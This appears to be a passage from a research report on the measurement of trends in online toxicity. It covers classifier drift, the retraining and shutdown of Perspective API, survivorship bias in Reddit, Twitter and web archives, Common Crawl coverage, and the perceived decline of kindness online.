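The measured share of toxic comments rises by about a third, although comments are no more toxic than before. False alarms have such a large effect because harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1. Even if the tool had started to catch every toxic comment, the measured share would have risen only to 6.9%. The same problem makes the emotion trends in headlines uncertain.

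Something similar happened in a real test. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, ran Perspective and other classifiers on Reddit posts that people had labelled as hateful or not. They published accuracy scores for each year, from which the error rates can be roughly worked out:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, according to people | 38% | 31% |
| Perspective's hit rate | 23% | 44% |
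| Perspective's false-alarm rate | 6% | 15% |
| Flagged by Perspective | 13% | 24% |

Hateful posts became less common in this dataset, but the share of posts that Perspective flagged almost doubled. Anyone using Perspective to track hate speech would have concluded that it was increasing. Perspective is meant to detect toxicity rather than hate, so some of its "false alarms" may have been rude but not hateful. The dataset was built for research on online attacks, so it doesn't show how common hate was on Reddit.

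### When words change their meaning

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) point out in *No Time Like the Present* that "sick" and "wicked" were once purely negative words and can now be praise. Other words have become insults. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give the example of "gammon", a kind of ham that became a term of political abuse.

In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) searched American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024 for words with a harmless older meaning and a later abusive one. They started with about 21,000 offensive terms and ended with 19, including "snowflake", "curry" and "pansy". The harmless meanings are still in use. "Snowflake" appears more than 10,000 times in the old newspapers, so a word list that treated it as an insult would wrongly count many weather reports as abusive.

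That kind of error makes the past look ruder than it was. But a modern tool may also miss insults that have gone out of use, which makes the past look kinder. Franzese and colleagues found no words that had moved from abusive to harmless, but they acknowledge that their sources could explain this. Newspaper editors kept most abusive language out of print, so the search had little chance of finding old insults. A researcher can't assume that the two kinds of error cancel out.

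#### How quickly classifiers age

Trained classifiers also become less accurate as language changes. Justen and colleagues studied 256,173 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had read every comment before publication and rejected about 17,000.

The researchers trained two classifiers on equal amounts of data to predict which comments the moderators rejected. One learned only from the first year, and the other from the whole period. Both then classified the same unseen comments from the last eight months.

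They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of abusive comments caught with the share of flagged comments that are abusive. The classifier trained on older comments scored 0.590, compared with 0.632 for the other. The gap grew from about 0.04 in November 2019 to 0.10 in June 2020, when the older classifier scored 0.473. Covid-19 had filled the comments with words missing from its training data, such as "lockdown".

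In a second test, the researchers divided the comments into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tried it on the others. Classifiers lost up to 0.31 points when applied to later comments, but little or nothing when applied to earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest that news stories build on older ones, so recent comments still contain much of the earlier vocabulary. This is mildly reassuring, because most long-run studies apply a recent tool to older text. But these comments span only 20 months, so the result may not hold for much older text, such as Usenet posts from 1992.

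Justen and colleagues also describe how *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020) tested two classifiers on Italian tweets about immigrants. The classifiers were trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested on each month from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, the F1 score fell by 0.227 for a neural network and by 0.284 for a simpler model.

A classifier's F1 score can fall without the classifier getting worse, because the score also falls when abusive text becomes rarer. In the test by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, the F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Judging by the published scores, it flagged about 80% of hateful posts in both years, and its false-alarm rate rose only from about 30% to 36%. The F1 score fell mostly because hateful posts went from half of the dataset to less than a third. The same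 effect could explain part of the Italian decline, but not the gap between the two German classifiers, which were tested on the same comments.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) found that time had a larger effect on datasets that covered more years or were collected by keyword search. This is a reason for extra caution about long-run research and about studies that select posts from a list of slurs.

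#### Text from before living memory

Studies of books and newspapers go back much further. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) took 200 short modern texts that people had labelled by emotion and had a language model rewrite each one in the English of several earlier periods. They then ran the same emotion classifier on every version. The classifier was right about 82% of the time on the originals, and its accuracy fell steadily as the language became more archaic.

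The rewriting may have changed the emotion of some texts, so classifier error may not account for all of the fall. But Johansen and colleagues argue that genuine historical prose would be even harder to classify than a modern imitation.

They also had GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, label 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books, and compared its labels with their own careful readings. The two matched on 94% of judgements about whether a paragraph expressed each of six emotions. High agreement is easy to reach here because most paragraphs don't express any given emotion. If only 6% of paragraphs were angry, a model that never detected anger would also be right 94% of the time. The F1 score was 0.69 for the six emotions and 0.60 for irony, which was an important part of the period's rhetoric.

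Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent proof that their labels were better, so they analysed two of the disputed paragraphs in detail. They concluded that the model's labels did not account for the historical context and misrepresented the writers' positions.

Errors on old text can all point in the same direction. Dobranić, Munda and colleagues (2026), in *Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs*, tested language models on Slovene newspapers published before the First World War. The task was to decide whether a newspaper had mentioned a nationality or other group positively, negatively or neutrally. The accuracy figures for their chosen model imply these totals:

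| | People's labels | Model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40 | 30 |
| Neutral | 287 | 247 |
| Negative | 44 | 94 |

People found almost as many positive mentions as negative ones, but the model found three times as many negative ones. If the model were accurate on modern newspapers, comparing the two periods would wrongly suggest that the press had become much kinder since 1914. The newspapers' age may not be the only reason for the model's errors, since the scanned text contained many misread letters.

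Older text isn't always harder to score. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2025) compared several tools with human ratings of literary sentences. Two popular word lists matched the ratings slightly better on Danish hymns from 1798 to 1873 (correlations of 0.52 and 0.54) than on Ernest Hemingway's prose from 1952 (0.43 and 0.45). However, the hymns had first gone through Google Translate, which may have modernised their wording.

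The best result on the hymns, a correlation of 0.69, came from a new method that used example sentences from the same literary collection. This suggests that researchers can get more accurate scores by building a tool from the kind of text they're studying. But if they build a separate tool for each period, a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in 1850 as in 1950.

### The rise and closure of Perspective

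Changes to the tool itself are easier to prevent, but the history of Perspective shows how they can go unnoticed. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 after working with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. It was free, fast and easy to use, and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

Much of the evidence about online hostility depends on Perspective, including the comparison between Usenet and later platforms and the study of tweets by members of Congress. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. In 50 of them, researchers used it to measure online discussion. In others, they used it to evaluate language models or filter their training text, or compared it with other classifiers.

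#### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time but gave the versions no numbers and published no full list of changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this could change the scores. In February 2023, the team rescored about 99,000 short passages of web text that other researchers had scored by September 2020. The number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 passages changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

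If researchers had scored web text as it appeared each year, they might have reported that toxicity nearly halved between 2020 and 2023, even though only the tool had changed.

This dataset probably exaggerates the effect on ordinary text. By design, it includes as many passages with very high scores as with very low ones. Highly toxic text is rare on the web, so the high-scoring group would have included many passages that the 2020 version had overrated. A new version would give many of these lower scores even if it were no more lenient overall. The test therefore shows that scores from different dates aren't comparable, but not how far a typical trend would be distorted.

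#### Uneven errors

Even without retraining, Perspective can also produce a false trend if it scores some groups or languages more harshly and their share of the text changes. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) translated German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, about ten times as many tweets counted as toxic in German as in English.

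Translation doesn't seem to explain the difference, although it can soften an insult. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation, and German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones. A site's measured toxicity would therefore rise as its share of German users grew, even if everyone was equally polite. Hartmann and colleagues describe similar problems within English. Perspective flagged African-American English too often and, at least in its early years, gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

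They also cite a test on tweets by members of Congress, in which Perspective's F1 score for political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. This weakens the evidence from Frimer and colleagues that Congress became ruder on Twitter but doesn't overturn it, because a poor measure can still detect a real rise if its errors stay the same from year to year. Törnberg and Chueri also found a rise using different tools, although their data begin in 2017.

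#### After 31 December 2026

Perspective will close at the end of 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw won't directly help users move to a replacement.

After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat an old study's measurements or extend its series with the same tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new tool on the same text and compare the scores. This will help link old results with new ones, but only for similar kinds of text, since the gap between two tools' scores may differ between forum comments and news.

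Some replacements can also change without users noticing. OpenAI, for example, offers a free moderation service under a name that always points to the latest model. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, avoids this problem because researchers can keep their own copy. But it was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of what is toxic. Researchers who use a general-purpose language model instead need to record both the model and the exact instructions they gave it.

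### What one version fixes

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text in a study with the same version of the tool. This removes the effect of retraining, and any study of change over time should do at least this much. A saved copy of an open model also lets other researchers repeat the work years later.

But in the first example, the false-alarm rate doubled because the language changed, even though the tool stayed the same. Using a single version can't prevent this, and it applies the same standard of rudeness to every decade, whatever people considered rude at the time. Someone has to read some of the text to find out whether the tool's errors have changed.

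### Correcting the trend by hand

Johansen and colleagues recommend a remedy called prediction-powered inference. Researchers label a random sample of texts by hand, compare those labels with the tool's, and subtract the average error from the tool's overall result. In its simplest form:

**Corrected share = share flagged by the tool in all texts − (share flagged by the tool in the sample − share labelled toxic by people in the sample)**

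In the first example, the researcher could label 1,000 random comments from each year. If both samples happened to match the full set of comments exactly, the results would be:

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool, all comments | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Flagged by the tool, sample | 54 of 1,000 | 73 of 1,000 |
| Toxic according to people, sample | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Tool's bias | +0.4 points | +2.3 points |
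| Corrected share | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The false rise disappears, but only because each year has its own sample. If the researcher combined the samples and corrected both years by the average bias of 1.35 points, the shares would be 4.05% and 5.95%, and the false rise would be as large as before. A single accuracy figure for a whole study therefore can't show whether its trend is real.

Johansen and colleagues tried a more complex version of the method on tax records from Stockholm in 1920, where they already knew the right answer. They used a classifier to guess each taxpayer's sex from their name, then estimated the gap between men's and women's incomes. The classifier was right 81% of the time, but the estimated gap was too small, at 0.713 on a logarithmic scale rather than 0.822. They then corrected the estimate to 0.814 using the true sex of 326 randomly chosen people.

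#### How many labels does it take?

Real samples vary by chance, so with 1,000 labels, the corrected share for 2025 would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The researcher couldn't confidently tell a steady 5% from a rise to 6%. To reduce the margin to half a point, they would need about 8,000 labels for that year alone.

Johansen and colleagues explain that combining the tool with hand labels makes the result more precise only if the tool's errors vary less than the thing it is measuring. In 2025, only 50 of every 1,000 comments are toxic, but the tool makes 53 mistakes, so the researcher would get a slightly more precise answer by using the hand labels alone. In 2005, the tool raises fewer false alarms, so it reduces the margin of error by about a sixth. Toxic comments are usually rare, so a tool that seems accurate may add little to a good hand-labelled sample.

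Researchers can get more from the same number of labels by checking more of the comments that the tool flagged, then weighting each comment to correct for this. But they must choose comments at random within each group and know the chance of selection. If they label only famous threads or whatever is easiest to find, the correction is invalid.

### Whose standards should the labels follow?

Hand labels can correct a tool's mistakes, but labellers still have to decide what counts as abuse. They should first work out what the words meant at the time. Someone who took "retarded" as a slur in an old article about slow plant growth would misread it. Johansen and colleagues recommend that labellers learn who wrote a text, for whom and in what circumstances before they judge it.

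Even when a text's meaning is clear, readers in different decades may judge it by different standards. A newspaper column from 1955 might argue in calm language that women shouldn't be managers. Many readers at the time would have found this unremarkable, but many would now call it sexist. Neither label is a mistake, so the right choice depends on the research question.

Today's standards are suitable for studying how past writing would strike a present-day reader. They keep the definition the same for every year, so they are also better for finding out whether the way people write has changed. Each period's own standards are better for finding out whether people at the time found their discussions hostile.

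Judgements made at the time, such as Reddit's downvotes and the German moderators' decisions, are the best evidence of those older standards. But a newspaper may reject more comments because of a new law or a stricter manager, as Justen and colleagues point out, even if readers feel the same as before. Standards can also broaden. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite research which found that concepts of harm had come to cover more kinds of behaviour over the past 50 years. If so, labels that follow each period's standards could show a rise in abuse even if people wrote the same things.

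Language models aren't yet a reliable substitute for readers from the period. Franzese and colleagues looked for words that had become or stopped being offensive by asking two of Google's Gemini models to judge words first as an early twentieth-century linguist and then as a modern one. Repeated runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words, and runs of different models agreed on about 5%. Johansen and colleagues also warn that a model told to take a historical point of view will mix in modern knowledge when it runs out of historical facts.

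Present-day labellers can be inconsistent too. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites evidence that people's judgements of abusive language shift between labelling sessions. If a team labels the comments from 1995 in January and those from 2025 in June, a change in the team's judgement could look like a change in the comments. They can avoid this by mixing the years in every session.

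Researchers with enough time could label the same samples twice, once by today's standards and once by the standards of the time each was written. If abuse stayed level by today's standards but rose by the standards of each period, this would suggest that people had become less tolerant of rudeness rather than ruder.

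## Which text survives to be counted?

Even a perfect tool can only score text that still exists. Many hostile comments disappear before anyone collects them, because moderators remove them, their authors delete them or nobody makes a copy. Researchers call this distortion survivorship bias. It usually makes text look less hostile than it was, but its effect on a trend depends on whether more hostile text is missing from the early years or the later ones.

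Missing text causes no bias if hostile comments and other comments disappear at the same rate:

**Surviving toxic share = (true toxic share × survival rate of toxic comments) ÷ survival rate of all comments**

Suppose that 8% of comments were toxic in both 2005 and 2025, and that every comment from 2025 survives. If half of the toxic comments and half of the others survive from 2005, the toxic share of that year's surviving comments is still 8%. But if only 30% of the toxic comments survive from 2005, along with 50% of the others, the share falls to about 5%. A researcher would then measure a rise from 5% to 8%, even though the true share stayed the same.

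### Who writes the comments?

A site's tone depends first on who chooses to write there. Political forums are ruder than most, which could be due to the subject or to the people who join. In *The social media discourse of engaged partisans is toxic*, Mamakos and Finkel (2023) tested whether people who are rude everywhere are more likely to join political discussions. They analysed hundreds of millions of Reddit comments written by more than 6.3 million users between 2011 and 2022.

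A forum counted as partisan if its commenters leaned heavily towards one side of American politics, even if its subject was something like wrestling. Nonpartisan forums had nonpolitical subjects and drew commenters about equally from both sides. Among the roughly one million users who had commented at least five times in each kind of forum, those who were more toxic in partisan forums also tended to be more toxic in nonpartisan ones (correlation 0.47).

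These users were also more toxic than the 5.3 million who stayed out of partisan forums, even in discussions of films or programming. In the average nonpartisan forum, toxicity was 13% higher among people who also wrote in partisan forums on one side, and 26% higher among people who wrote in them on both sides.

Mamakos and Finkel followed the same users over time and found that their previous partisan activity explained almost none of the variation in their toxicity elsewhere. This fits better with rude people choosing partisan forums than with the forums teaching them to be rude, although they could have picked up the habit outside Reddit.

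A growing interest in politics can therefore raise a site's average toxicity through a composition effect. Suppose that politically active users have an average toxicity score of 0.126 and other users average 0.100. If the politically active users' share of comments grows from 20% to 50%, the site's average rises from 0.105 to 0.113, or about 7%. But this happens only if politics attracts more of these users or gets them to write more. If they move from a film forum to a political one on the same site and stay equally rude, the site's average doesn't change.

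### Moderation and closed forums

Moderators may remove hostile comments. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated how often moderators did so in 97 of Reddit's most popular forums. They looked for eight kinds of behaviour that nearly all of these forums prohibit, including personal attacks, bigotry and misogynistic slurs. Classifiers picked out suspicious comments, and trained people checked a sample.

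| | 2016–17 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations that moderators removed | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Violations as a share of the remaining comments | 6.4% | 4.4% |

In 2020, moderators removed violations at twice the earlier rate, but this explains little of the fall in the second row. If they had still removed only 4.9% of violations, violations would have made up about 4.7% of the remaining comments rather than 4.4%. The rest of the fall could be chance, because the 2020 sample covers only three weeks and the margins of error are wide enough for the true share to have been about 6% in both periods.

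Stricter moderation makes recent text look kinder, so it can hide a rise in hostility. The size of this bias depends on the kind of hostility, because moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political comments, misogyny and vulgarity. A study of racist abuse would therefore lose more of its evidence than a study of swearing.

Some sites moderate comments before publishing them. The German newspaper in Justen and colleagues' study rejected about one comment in 15 this way, so no outside archive could contain those comments.

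When a site closes a whole forum, much more text can disappear at once. Park and colleagues began with a list of 100 popular forums, but three no longer existed, including r/The_Donald and r/Incels, which Reddit had banned. The researchers left them out of both periods, so the closures didn't distort their comparison. But someone who collected Reddit's history from the live site after the bans would get text that was kinder than what users had read at the time.

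### Deleted tweets and suspended accounts

A comment that gets past the moderators may still disappear later. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) measured these losses on Twitter, using a 1% sample that the Internet Archive had saved as people posted. Of 3.48 million tweets from 2020, only 61% were still available when Elmas tried to download them again in October 2021. Across all the datasets in the study, suspended accounts accounted for 54% of the missing tweets, deletions for 34% and accounts that had become private for 10%.

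Tweets on some controversial subjects were much less likely to survive. In January 2021, Twitter announced that it had suspended 70,000 accounts for promoting the conspiracy theory QAnon. By October, only 15% of the tweets about QAnon remained.

However, hateful tweets about most controversial topics survived at about the same rate as other tweets. Elmas counted a tweet as hateful if any of six Perspective scores, such as those for insults and threats, was above 0.61. The gap in survival was wider for some everyday topics, such as the iPhone, where 69% of all tweets survived but only 56% of the hateful ones. At those rates, if 10% of the original tweets had been hateful, about 8% of the survivors would be.

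The largest fall in the hateful share of any dataset was from 17.5% to 13.2%. In the QAnon dataset, the share rose by 5.4 percentage points, perhaps because Twitter had removed the theory's enthusiastic supporters and left its angry critics.

The losses also depended on the opinion expressed. In a set of tweets from 2018 and 2019 about immigration, 46% of those that presented immigrants as a threat survived, compared with about 65% of those that presented them as heroes or victims.

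If a researcher downloads many years of tweets at once, the oldest have had the most time to disappear. More than half of the tweets in Elmas's datasets from 2016 were gone. If hateful tweets keep disappearing faster than others, the early years will look less hateful than they were, and the trend will rise too steeply. Frimer and colleagues downloaded old tweets by members of Congress, so they would have missed any rude ones the politicians had already deleted. It isn't clear how much this matters, because Elmas's results don't show whether the gap between hateful tweets and others widens with age.

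These losses also make studies hard to repeat. Platforms often forbid researchers from sharing posts directly, so many teams publish only the posts' ID numbers. Anyone who uses these to download the posts again gets only those that are still online.

### Gaps in the Reddit archive

Most long-run research on Reddit depends on a collection that Jason Baumgartner released in July 2015, which later became part of the Pushshift archive. Reddit numbers its comments in sequence, so Baumgartner wrote a program that requested every number, 100 at a time. Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, checked the collection for missing numbers.

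| | Missing comments | Missing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2016 | 0.9 million (0.043%) | 1.5 million (0.65%) |
| Up to June 2017 | 35.8 million | 27.8 million |

Some of the missing numbers may never have belonged to public text. The researchers checked about 667,000 missing comment numbers and found that about 101,000 belonged to real comments. The gaps came in bursts, including one during a protest in which many forums went private. Later, about 1% of each month's text was missing.

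Gaps of this size can't create a large trend in the average. If 1% of a month's comments are missing and 5% of the archived ones are toxic, the true toxic share is between 4.95%, if none of the missing comments are toxic, and 5.95%, if all of them are.

The gaps matter more to studies that follow individuals. Gaffney and Matias estimated that the average user had about a 4% chance of missing at least one comment, but for about 2% of users, mostly the more prolific ones, the chance was at least 50%. Very early data may also be too sparse and noisy to use, and Blumer and Kleinberg removed users who had started commenting before 2009 for this reason.

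Deleted comments are a bigger problem for measuring tone. When Baumgartner's program requested one, Reddit returned only a notice that the comment had existed. Baumgartner collected the text from before July 2015 retrospectively, so moderators or authors had about five years to delete a rude comment from 2010. Pushshift has collected comments in real time since 2015, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), so it may have copies of rude comments that moderators or authors removed soon afterwards.

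This change could make Reddit seem to become ruder around 2015. The effect of moderation alone is probably small, since moderators removed only about 5% of violations in 2016–17, but users' own deletions would add to it. The change could also affect Blumer and Kleinberg's results, because someone who joined in 2013 may have lost more of their early rude comments than their later ones, and would then seem to have grown more toxic. But this can't explain the upward trend among people who joined well after 2015. Pushshift records when it retrieved each comment, so researchers could test for the problem by comparing comments retrieved after similar delays.

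Deleted accounts make it harder to tell whether a site's tone changed because its users changed or because newcomers replaced them. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) reports that about a quarter of the archived comments came from accounts that no longer existed. Where the text of these comments survives, it still counts towards the site's average tone, but researchers can't tell which comments came from the same person.

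### When researchers lose access

By 2020, Facebook and Twitter had restricted the interfaces (APIs) that researchers' programs used to request data, and Baumgartner and colleagues wrote that year of a "post-API age". In 2023, Twitter ended free data access for researchers and Reddit cut off Pushshift's general access.

Older copies of Reddit data still circulate. *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (2026), for example, took its data from Academic Torrents, a non-profit file-sharing service. But a copy lacks comments written after it was made.

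Losing access to data probably helps explain why the long series on Reddit and Twitter end in 2022 or 2023. The loss doesn't itself make text look ruder or kinder, but researchers studying later years often have to use sites that are still open, such as GitHub. If they join those results to an older Twitter series, a change of platform could look like a change in tone.

### Usenet and the early web

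Usenet servers usually kept messages for only a limited time, so today's collections depend on what people and companies saved. Authors could also ask archives not to keep a message. If people saved technical advice more carefully than quarrels, the surviving messages would make Usenet look kinder than it was. But people may also have taken care to save the most spectacular quarrels. Neither the size nor the direction of this bias is known, which is another reason to treat Avalle and colleagues' figures for Usenet as rough.

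Most of the early web has gone offline. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a 2021 study that found 72% of the 1998 links in *New York Times* articles were dead. Newer pages may disappear faster. *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) reports that web addresses from the early 2000s lasted six or seven years, while those from 2003 to 2021 lasted six months to three years.

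These figures don't show whether the lost pages were hostile, because a forum whose members fell out and a knitting site whose owner stopped paying for it both count as dead. But the old text still on today's web comes only from sites that someone has kept running for decades, and those are unlikely to be typical.

#### A more balanced sample

The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages, has copies of many dead pages. But the Archive saved popular sites more often than obscure ones, and far fewer pages in the 1990s than later. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampling method designed to reduce these imbalances.

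The researchers started with an index that sorts the Archive's 1.75 trillion entries by web address and lists every 6,000th one. A page with more than 6,000 saved copies is certain to appear in it, while a page with 60 copies has about a 1% chance. A few popular sites made up nearly half of the index.

The researchers removed images, scripts and other files that people don't read, and sorted the remaining 92 million pages by the year the Archive first saved them. They reduced the share of large sites such as Yahoo and Twitter by sampling on a logarithmic scale. In a simple version of this rule, a site with a million pages contributes twice as many as a site with a thousand, rather than a thousand times as many. The final sample has 27.3 million addresses. About 65% of them no longer worked in 2023, so a sample of live pages would have missed most of them.

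The team wanted a million addresses for each year from 1996 to 2021, but collected only 1.2 million for the first five years combined, even after adding the home pages of sites for which it had found only inner pages. A home page is less likely to contain an argument than a thread deep inside a forum, so the early web may look more polite in this sample than it was.

The method stops a few large sites from dominating a trend, but it can't recover pages that nobody saved. Garg and colleagues say an unbiased collection of web pages probably doesn't exist.

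Recent discussions may be missing from pages that the Archive did save. Many sites now load their text after the page opens, and a saved Twitter page often contains the layout but not the tweets. If the arguments on old forums are preserved but those on newer ones are not, the web will seem to have grown kinder.

### Common Crawl's wider reach

Developers of language models rely more on Common Crawl than on the Internet Archive. In 2017, Common Crawl's crawls typically held about three billion pages each, and the selection of pages depended partly on which hosts (roughly, websites) the crawler started from.

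Common Crawl greatly expanded these starting points that year. Its *February 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) reports adding pages within two links of the home pages of the 5 million top-ranked hosts. Later announcements give 16 million hosts for April, 25 million for May, 60 million for September and 80 million for October. The February, April and May crawls were about the same size, so the extra sites must have taken space from others.

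The expansion also changed the pretraining corpora that developers built from these crawls. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) reports that in 2017 the number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. The mix of subjects also changed more sharply that year than in any other.

As with Google Books, someone who measured the tone of these corpora year by year might mistake a change in the collection for a change in how people write. The error could go in either direction, since the added sites could include both cheerful small businesses and unmoderated forums. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by following only the hosts that appear both before and after 2017. But the results would then describe only sites that lasted, and the crawler might still have saved different pages from them each year.

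Even consecutive Common Crawl crawls can differ a great deal. Only about 40% of the addresses in the May 2017 crawl had also been in April's. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that any analysis of change over time in this data has to deal with differences between crawls.

Comparing the overlap between crawls is one way to find out whether coverage has changed. If a crawler picked half of all web pages at random each time, two crawls made moments apart would share half of their pages. Crawls made further apart would share fewer, because some pages would have disappeared. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) extrapolates the overlap back to a gap of zero to estimate what fraction of the web a crawler reaches. However, real crawlers favour well-connected pages rather than choosing at random, and the method can't yet distinguish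 a growing web from shrinking coverage.

### Why comments may not reach a pretraining corpus

Much of the evidence for rising hostility comes from comments and tweets, but pretraining corpora may contain few of them. After a crawler saves a page, an extraction program is designed to keep the main text and discard menus, headers and other clutter. It often discards the comments too, so a news page may contribute its article to the corpus without the hostile comments below it.

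An extraction rule can exclude nearly all short comments. Dolezal and colleagues extracted text from new websites with a program called Trafilatura, then applied a 100-word minimum. The comment "You are an idiot and you always were" has eight words, so it could enter their sample only as part of a much longer paragraph. They did not measure how many comments they lost, and developers of pretraining corpora use other rules, so the typical loss is unknown.

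A hypothetical example shows how much the loss could matter. Suppose comments make up 20% of the text on saved web pages, and extraction removes 90% of them. Over ten years, the toxic share of comments rises from 5% to 10%, while the toxic share of other text stays at 1%.

| | Start | Ten years later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic share of comments | 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Toxic share of all text on the pages | 1.8% | 2.8% | 56% |
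| Toxic share after extraction | 1.10% | 1.22% | 11% |

Readers would see a large rise in toxicity, but the text left for training would hardly change. The trend towards negative headlines is more likely to appear in that text, because extraction programs are designed to keep articles.

Developers then filter the extracted text, often with a classifier that scores its quality. FineWeb-Edu, for example, keeps pages that its classifier rates as educational. Thomas and colleagues found that the average educational score in FineWeb was nearly constant from year to year, so the filter probably didn't cause the other changes they found in the text. But a filter can also hide a trend. If the number of angry pages on the web doubled and the filter rejected all of them, the corpus wouldn't reflect the increase.

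Some developers also add posts from forums such as Reddit directly rather than extracting them from web pages. Trends in comments matter much more for those corpora, which also have the same gaps and deletions as the archive the posts came from.

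## Why do people feel that the internet used to be kinder?

People probably remember the past as kinder than it was, and they overestimate how many internet users post abuse. Either error could make the internet seem less kind than it used to be when it isn't. But these errors don't rule out a real decline in kindness, and readers may see more hostility than they used to even if people write no more of it.

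### A complaint older than the internet

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions about whether other people's morals had changed, which pollsters put to about 221,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morals had declined. This answer was about as common in the early surveys as in the late ones, so Americans were reporting a decline long before the internet was in wide use. Surveys from 59 other countries gave similar results. A replication by Clearer Thinking also found that people perceive a decline, though it did not test whether they are right.

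The surveys did not ask about the internet in particular. But Mastroianni told the podcast Big Brains (2023) that social media was one of the most common reasons participants in the researchers' own surveys gave for the decline. They said it was easier to insult someone online than face to face. The few who thought people had become nicer also credited social media, saying it had brought people together.

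If people had been getting steadily worse, people's descriptions of the present should have become gloomier. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about the present that pollsters had asked at least twice, at least ten years apart. About 4.5 million Americans answered them between 1965 and 2020. Some questions asked whether people in general were helpful, and others asked about specific events, such as whether respondents had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. The answers hardly changed, and on average the survey year explained less than 0.3% of the variation in them.

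Some evidence also comes from behaviour. In laboratory games where players can share money or be greedy, cooperation rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017. Mastroianni and Gilbert offered to pay people for guessing this trend accurately, but people guessed that cooperation had fallen by about 10 points.

### How attention and memory could create a decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases work together. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good behaviour, and the news reports more of it, so the present always looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time.

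Suppose a forum member notices six nasty exchanges and four kind ones every year, so that each year seems 40% kind at the time. Ten years later, they have forgotten half of the nasty exchanges from the first year but none of the kind ones, so that year now seems 57% kind (4 out of 7). The forum seems to have become less kind, although the mix of exchanges was the same every year.

The illusion should be weaker when people see mostly good behaviour, as they do among friends. If the member had noticed nine kind exchanges for every nasty one, the same forgetting would have raised the share of kind exchanges remembered from the first year only from 90% to 95%. Good memories also fade a little, so friends might even seem to have improved.

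To test this, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 283 Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in 2005 and 2020, on a seven-point scale. Participants rated people in general 0.36 points lower in 2020 than in 2005, but rated people they had known throughout those years 0.23 points higher.

The illusion should also disappear for years that people can't remember. Another 387 participants rated people in general at five points in time:

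| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| When the participant was 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Participants of different ages said the decline began around the time they were born, which a single historical event can't easily explain. As Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge, these results fit their explanation but don't prove it. People have many other reasons to think well of their friends.

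The result for friends may also apply online. Someone who used to post in a small forum where they knew the regulars, and now reads strangers' posts on a large platform, could feel that people have become worse even if the strangers behave as well as the regulars did.

### Did people really stay the same?

The evidence that people report a decline is stronger than the evidence that they are wrong. Scott Alexander notes in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* on Astral Codex Ten that most of the survey questions about the present cover only about 2000 to 2015, and only four of the American series go back to the 1960s or 1970s. People who miss the good old days are usually thinking of a longer period.

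Survey answers can also stay the same while conditions change. About a third of Americans in the 1960s said they were afraid to walk alone at night near their homes. The figure is similar today, although Alexander's data show about 2.5 times as much violent crime as there was then, possibly because many people moved to the suburbs. Similarly, someone who left a hostile forum for a well-moderated one might report no more abuse than before.

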